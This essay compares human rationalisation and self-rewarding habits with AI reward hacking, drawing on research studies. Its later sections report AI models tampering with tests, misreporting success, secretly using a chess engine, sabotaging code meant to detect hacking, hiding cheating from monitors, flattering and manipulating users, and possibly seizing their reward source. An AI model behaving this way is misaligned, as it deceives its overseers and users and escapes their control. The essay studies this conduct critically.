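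This result has held up well. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 56 comparisons involving more than 6,500 people. About 40 percent avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone received it. Someone who skips the calorie count is in a similar position, but the person they may harm is themselves, ten years later.

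An even simpler way to avoid an unwelcome fact may be to stay too occupied to think about it, as when someone watches a series instead of doing a tax return. According to a hypothesis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, this avoidance also keeps the binge going. After three more episodes, thinking about the tax return would feel worse, so a fourth becomes more attractive. On this account, the viewer doesn't need to enjoy the programme much, and doesn't need an excuse because they never consider whether they should be watching.

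Nobody seems to have tested this loop directly. In experiments reported in *Watching Your Troubles Away* (2003), by Sophia Moskalenko and Steven Heine, people told they had done badly on a test then watched television for longer than people told they had done well. That supports the idea that people use television to escape bad thoughts about themselves, but not the claim that the need grows with each episode. Some people also binge because the story is good or because the next episode starts automatically. One test would be to interrupt viewers at random with a question about their plans for the evening. If the hypothesis is right, the interruption should make more difference to viewers with something urgent to do than to those with nothing to do.

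### Treats, ambition and being needed

People often justify what they are doing with a single word. Calling a biscuit a "treat" implies that it is rare and deserved. In experiments that tested parts of this, people ate more when they thought they had worked harder, and many declined to learn how many calories were in a meal. What researchers call a food can also matter. In a 2018 experiment led by Jane Ogden, women ate the same pasta labelled as a snack or a meal, and those who had eaten a "snack" standing up ate more sweets afterwards. The result doesn't show that the word "treat" makes people eat biscuits they would rather not eat. The word is accurate for someone who has a biscuit only on Saturdays, but for someone who has one every night, it may be more a habit of speech than an explanation.

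"Ambition" is a respectable name for wanting to rise. The evidence on managers suggests how the word might keep someone in a contest they usually lose, because they remember their past results as better than they were and expect to win next time. Nobody has shown that people work longer hours because they call themselves ambitious, or that they would stop if they called their motive wanting to beat their colleagues. The word is also accurate for many people. A surgeon who says she wants to be the best in her hospital may mean it, and her patients benefit.

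The case for "being needed at work" rests mostly on plausibility. A manager who answers forty emails a day and neglects her plan can say that her team depends on her. If she is mistaken, she may be flattering herself, or she may just remember her own work more easily than her team's. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how much each spouse did of 20 household activities. For 16 of the activities, the two shares added up to more than the whole. Spouses overestimated their part in causing arguments as well as in making breakfast, so they weren't just flattering themselves. They could remember their own contributions more easily than their partner's.

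The manager may therefore overrate how much her team needs her, because she has seen all of her own emails and few of anyone else's. She could check by taking a week off and asking what went wrong. If three clients left, she was right about how much she is needed. If the team coped well and she is disappointed to hear it, she may be answering the emails partly to feel needed.

### In defence of rationalisation

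In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people benefit from inventing reasons for what they have already done. Habits, instincts and social norms influence much of our behaviour without any reasoning, and they often contain useful information. Habits reflect what has worked for a person before, and norms what has worked for others. A person who asks what beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, and then adopts them, can use that information in later reasoning. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because the person didn't act for those reasons but they may still be good ones.

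A woman might walk home through the park every day for years without thinking about why. When a friend asks, she says she needs some quiet after work. She has never thought this before, and it may not be how the habit began. But the quiet may well do her good, and knowing this will help her choose between a flat near the park and a cheaper one beside a main road.

Cushman's argument is a good reason not to treat every invented explanation as self-deception, but it also suggests when rationalisation will mislead people. A habit contains useful information about what a person needs only if the rewards that built it were a good guide to those needs. Suppose a man checks his work email at ten every night because clearing the inbox gives him a small sense of progress. He concludes that he must be devoted to his clients, so he takes a job with more clients and longer hours. He has reasoned just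 as the woman did, but from a habit that may never have done him or his clients any good. He could have found out whether it helped his clients by asking if they wanted replies before morning.

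## How far the comparison with machines holds

AI developers also use rewards to build habits, and a model can learn habits that earn reward without doing the job. The boat that circled a lagoon for points could not explain what it was doing. Today's language models write software, operate other programs and give reasons in words, so we can compare them with people more closely. The comparison holds well for how reward hacking starts, but much less well for whom it harms and what limits it.

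### Machine reward hacking in 2026

Many AI models train on tasks that a computer program grades, such as repairing software until it passes a set of tests. Models increasingly cheat on such tasks, for example by interfering with the tests or looking up the answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent evidence of this cheating and was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. If developers block one way of cheating, a model will often try another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

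Models also cheat when they work for ordinary users. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more. In two of the studies Rogero cites, they generally did, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third study found less hacking among more capable models. The studies used different tasks, and a task that one model cheats on may be easy enough for another to complete without cheating.

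Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models long tasks, such as processing data, that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. Two Claude models never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 percent of cases. Thaman then made the honest route harder and left the shortcuts as they were. Every model took shortcuts more often, including the two Claude models, which did so in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of cases. An increase that small in a single model could be chance, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves are out of date.

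The type of training matters too. DeepSeek-V3 shares its basic design and early training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but its later training relied more on examples and less on reward, and it took shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. In each pair, the later model gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often. Such training often changes several things at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reward, though in all of them the model trained more on reward took more shortcuts.

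In one of the eight settings, which many shop workers would recognize, a model acted as a customer service agent and had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It could protect its score by leaving out the link when a customer was angry.

### Whose reward it is, and what limits it

People who game a measure at work resemble these models more than people who overeat sugar do, because somebody else chose their reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with companies, which can raise profits by finding loopholes in the law, for example to avoid tax.

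Reward hacking in a model is also defined by what its developers or users want, while in a person, in the sense used for sugar and status, it is defined by what that person needs or would want on reflection. A Lincoln Electric typist who was glad of the extra pay therefore gamed her employer's measure without hacking a reward of her own. Nobody knows whether a language model has needs or would want anything on reflection, so we can say that its hacks harm people, but not that they harm the model.

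Training also shapes behaviour more strongly than most human rewards do. A model may attempt the same type of task a huge number of times, and each success strengthens whatever led to it, including cheating. It doesn't get bored, so the theorem that steady pursuit of a proxy drives neglected goods to their lowest level describes machines better than people. The same persistence can be valuable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems. Some are discoveries, such as designs for physics experiments that had seemed impossible, and others are hacks, such as a game-playing program that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success.

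People stop pursuing a reward partly because they have had enough of it. Models have no such signal unless developers supply one, and the forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that training may instead teach them to keep going. If many training tasks give no reward for reporting that the job can't be done, only persistence is rewarded on those tasks. This is a guess, made without direct evidence of how companies train their models. But an employee whose manager never accepts "it can't be done by Friday" may learn to cut corners for the same reason.

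Developers therefore rely on limits outside the model. Thaman tried several, such as checking each step and keeping models away from files they didn't need. Shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of cases, while models completed about as many tasks as before. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes out, but Rogero warns that if they make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a model may keep cheating and learn to hide it. People also hide things from a strict boss, but most have a conscience that can restrain them when nobody is checking.

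### Reflexes and plans

A hack can come from a habit that reward has instilled or from the flexible pursuit of reward. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* makes this distinction and attributes many faults of current models to habit, because the faults persist even when the evidence in front of the model removes the original reason for them. Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking suggest that at least one model also pursues reward flexibly. According to Rogero, when a user's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded, OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training went on.

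People sometimes pursue a reward and sometimes act out of reflex. A salesman who stops pushing a product on the day its bonus ends was pursuing the bonus. A man who still checks his work email on holiday, when no client expects an answer, is probably acting out of reflex.

A learner that pursues reward flexibly might try to control the source of that reward. Bengio and colleagues compare this with a bear that performs tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish from its trainer. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system aiming at reward would likewise take over the mechanism that provides it. The nearest human case is taking a drug that acts directly on the brain's reward signals.

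In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner objects that reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it, which doesn't necessarily make a system want reward. The objection fits people fairly well, since most of us know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and still don't try it. But Bengio and colleagues' argument requires only that some systems aim at reward, and the result for o3 suggests that training can move a model toward doing so.

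### Biscuits on the way home

People who reward a learner usually expect it to understand what they mean. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had people train virtual dogs to walk home along a path without trampling a garden. The trainers could reward or punish every step. Some dogs ran on a program that used this feedback to infer what the trainer wanted, while others ran on programs designed to collect as much reward as possible.

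Suppose the house is four steps away, and the owner gives a biscuit for each step towards it and nothing for a step back. A dog that walks straight home gets four biscuits. A dog that takes three steps forward and then paces back and forth gets six biscuits in ten steps and never goes indoors. The owner could prevent this by taking away a biscuit for each step back, or by giving biscuits only at the door.

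In three experiments, each with 180 people, the trainers taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but had much more trouble getting the reward-collecting programs to finish the journey. These programs exploited loops in the feedback, and the trainers rarely corrected this by giving them less reward for the steps along the way. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child called Alex and the feedback was praise and scolding.

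A real child who gets a sweet for using the toilet will probably take it to mean they did the right thing, though some may also go back to try for another sweet. All the learners in these experiments were programs, so the results can't show how often a child would exploit the reward this way. They do help explain why people find it hard to design rewards for machines. A trainer who is used to children and colleagues relies on the learner to work out what the reward is for.

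### The loophole in a die roll

People also leave alone many loopholes they have noticed. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people made a private random draw, such as a coin toss or a die roll, and reported the result. Some results paid more than others, and nobody could check an individual's report. Someone who cared only about money would always claim the result that paid most.

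If people are paid a dollar for each spot they report on a die roll, an honest group will average about $3.50 and a group that always reports a six will average $6. Across 44,390 people in 47 countries, Abeler and colleagues found that people took only about a quarter of the possible gain from lying, which would make the average about $4.10 in the die example. Raising the stakes, in some studies to $50, hardly changed the result.

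The method shows that some people lied only a little, though it can't show how many lied in total. In studies with a six-sided die, for example, people reported the second-best result more often than chance would produce. Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments and found that people exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true result. They conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

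Lying about a die roll is closer to what the models do, because the liar also games a measure that somebody else set. It isn't reward hacking in the sense used for sugar, because the liar gets money they can spend. The figures don't show that people are more honest than machines, since even the worst model in Thaman's tests took a shortcut in only about one case in seven. But that model had to find the shortcut first, while anyone reporting a die roll can see the chance to lie. A fair comparison would give people and models the same task with the same loophole.

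### The reasons models give

Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72 percent of hacking episodes included an explicit reason for the shortcut, and these reasons often made it sound like good practice. One model that invented its results wrote that, with limited time, it should prioritize producing a valid submission.

An employee who had made up part of a report might say the same. But people in the choice-blindness experiments explained their choices afterwards, while these models wrote their reasoning as they worked, so the reasoning may have been part of a plan rather than an excuse. In the other 28 percent of episodes, someone monitoring the reasoning would have found no stated reason for the shortcut.

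There is better evidence of something like motivated reasoning in models. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll used reinforcement learning to give models certain tendencies, then gave them instructions that conflicted with those tendencies. The models produced plausible arguments for ignoring the instructions and played down the possible harm.

Other models served as Kunda's neutral observer. Most advanced models detected the motivated reasoning, but smaller ones missed some of it and were occasionally convinced by it. A wish steers this kind of reasoning in people, but a trained tendency was enough to steer it in the models being judged, so we don't have to suppose that they wished for anything.

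More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the models they compared gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the difference was often small. But two Claude models gamed their tasks most often, or tied for most often, when they didn't reason at all. The people who earned jokes in Hsee's experiment also chose better after someone asked them how many they wanted. A moment's thought may help both people and models, while longer deliberation may give them time to find a loophole or an excuse.

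### What counts as "your ability"

A model might also take a shortcut because the instructions were unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this in November with chess games that earned a point only for a win. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the instructions that the test would measure "your ability", but the model also had access to a strong chess program. It used the program in all 20 games, won 19 of them and never said in its final answer that it had used the program. Hoang then changed the wording of the instructions.

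| What the instructions said they would measure | Games in which the model used the chess program |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with a paragraph defining it | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| "Your own ability", defined only as "your own knowledge" | 3 of 10 |

In the five games that included the full definition, the model read the definition, played without the program and lost. It gave up the only point available, so an overriding drive to win can't explain its earlier behaviour. Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one.

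That is fair, but the paragraph came close to a ban by asking the model to rely on its own mind. The model may have understood the purpose of the test all along and needed a firmer rule to act on it. It also didn't mention the program, which counts against the innocent explanation, although the instructions didn't ask how it had played. Brendan Long, commenting on the post, makes the practical objection that Hoang could try 41 versions of the instructions and see which ones worked, but someone using a model for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

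General appeals may do little to prevent hacking. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which a model hacked a task in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "please do not cheat" made no difference. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, the model hacked in 95 percent of attempts. Hoang used a different model and task, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Hoang's definition also specified the intended method, much as "no biscuits after dinner" gives a dieter clearer guidance than "eat sensibly" does.

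### Permission to cheat

In the chess test, a different description changed what the model did. A technique called *inoculation prompting* uses a different description to change what the model learns from the same act.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and then it behaved badly in other ways that the training had not rewarded. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

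The researchers then repeated the training with an extra line in the instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked its tasks more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

A likely explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat tend to do other bad things. Practising forbidden cheating may therefore make a model more like a dishonest character in general. If the instructions allow the cheating, the model is doing as it was told. Similarly, people can bluff at poker without thinking of themselves as liars. But Rogero notes that researchers don't have a good understanding of why the technique works, and that others have found gaps in it.

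In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model could acquire the same attitude before the training began. They trained Llama 3.3, an openly available model, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. They then trained it on programming tasks where it could cheat, as they had done with copies that were not trained on the documents.

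Training on the documents did not protect the model. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, where higher is worse, hacking models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that were not. In the same experiment, inoculation prompting left models about as well behaved as ones that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried documents that linked reward hacking with a moral view that judges actions by their consequences. This time, as intended, models that learned to hack gave more answers reflecting that view. The researchers suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one setting, with four or five training runs for each condition. A much larger set of documents might have overridden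 the old association. They also cite another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting itself, so its success may depend on the model or the tasks.

What people call an act can affect what a model does and learns, but a favourable opinion of the act isn't enough to have that effect. There is less evidence about people, and it doesn't show that calling a biscuit a "treat" changes a person's character.

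Moral licensing is only loosely similar to inoculation prompting, although both involve something like permission. People who feel licensed by a good deed behave worse, while a model whose instructions permit it to cheat behaves better in other situations than it would have without permission. The model also doesn't need to do anything good first. The evidence for moral licensing is too weak to support predictions about machines.

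### Evolution as an analogy for training

If cheating can spread beyond what training rewarded, developers need some idea of what else a reward might produce, and people often look to evolution for ideas. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes. Training might likewise select a model for one thing and produce a system that pursues another.

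The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that evolution and AI training are different kinds of process. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain with certain innate rewards. A person's habits and values then develop over a lifetime of learning that natural selection can't supervise. AI developers adjust the same network that will later act, so Pope thinks training is more like one person's learning than like evolution. People's use of contraception would then be a poor guide to what models will do, and the way a person picks up a habit would be a better one.

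Turner and Pope had already recommended this second comparison in *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment* (2022). They argue that researchers should study how people come to care about things like their friends' happiness even though their innate rewards are quite simple.

A defender of the evolutionary analogy can reply that the mechanisms don't have to match, because evolution is still an example of strong selection for one thing producing minds that want something else. But a single example shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is under a different process.

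In research on reward hacking, models have mostly learned to cheat in the kinds of task where cheating earned reward, much as a person learns to like a food. But the sabotage in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment had earned no reward, so a learner can acquire behavior that its rewards did not directly reinforce.

Page reverses the comparison, using AI to explain human psychology. A designer can't give an agent an instruction for every situation, because even similar situations differ in details that can change the best action. The agent has to make its own decisions, so it can want something its designer didn't. This argument requires less similarity between humans and machines, since evolution and AI developers can face the same problem even if they solve it differently. Unlike evolution, developers can notice a bad reward and replace it.

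### Approval as a reward for both sides

Machine and human reward hacking can also reinforce each other. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, as a proxy for how helpful the answers are. People tend to take approval as a sign that others respect them. A chatbot can therefore be rewarded for flattery that makes its users feel respected, even if its answers don't help them.

In *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues define *social reward hacking* as an AI system's use of social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Examples include flattering users and discouraging them from ending a conversation. The paper describes this risk but doesn't measure how common it is.

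In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues had rewarded models for approval from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

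People like flattery too, even when it can harm their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

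These participants came close to hacking a reward. They got the feeling that someone was on their side, which normally comes from people who know them, and became less likely to make up with one of those people. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants would still have chosen the flattering model if they had known its effect. Some participants may also have been right about the conflict, in which case apologizing might not have helped them.

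Talking to a chatbot can also meet a need. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. In a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 people, led by Cathy Mengying Fang (2025), the heaviest daily users were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it.
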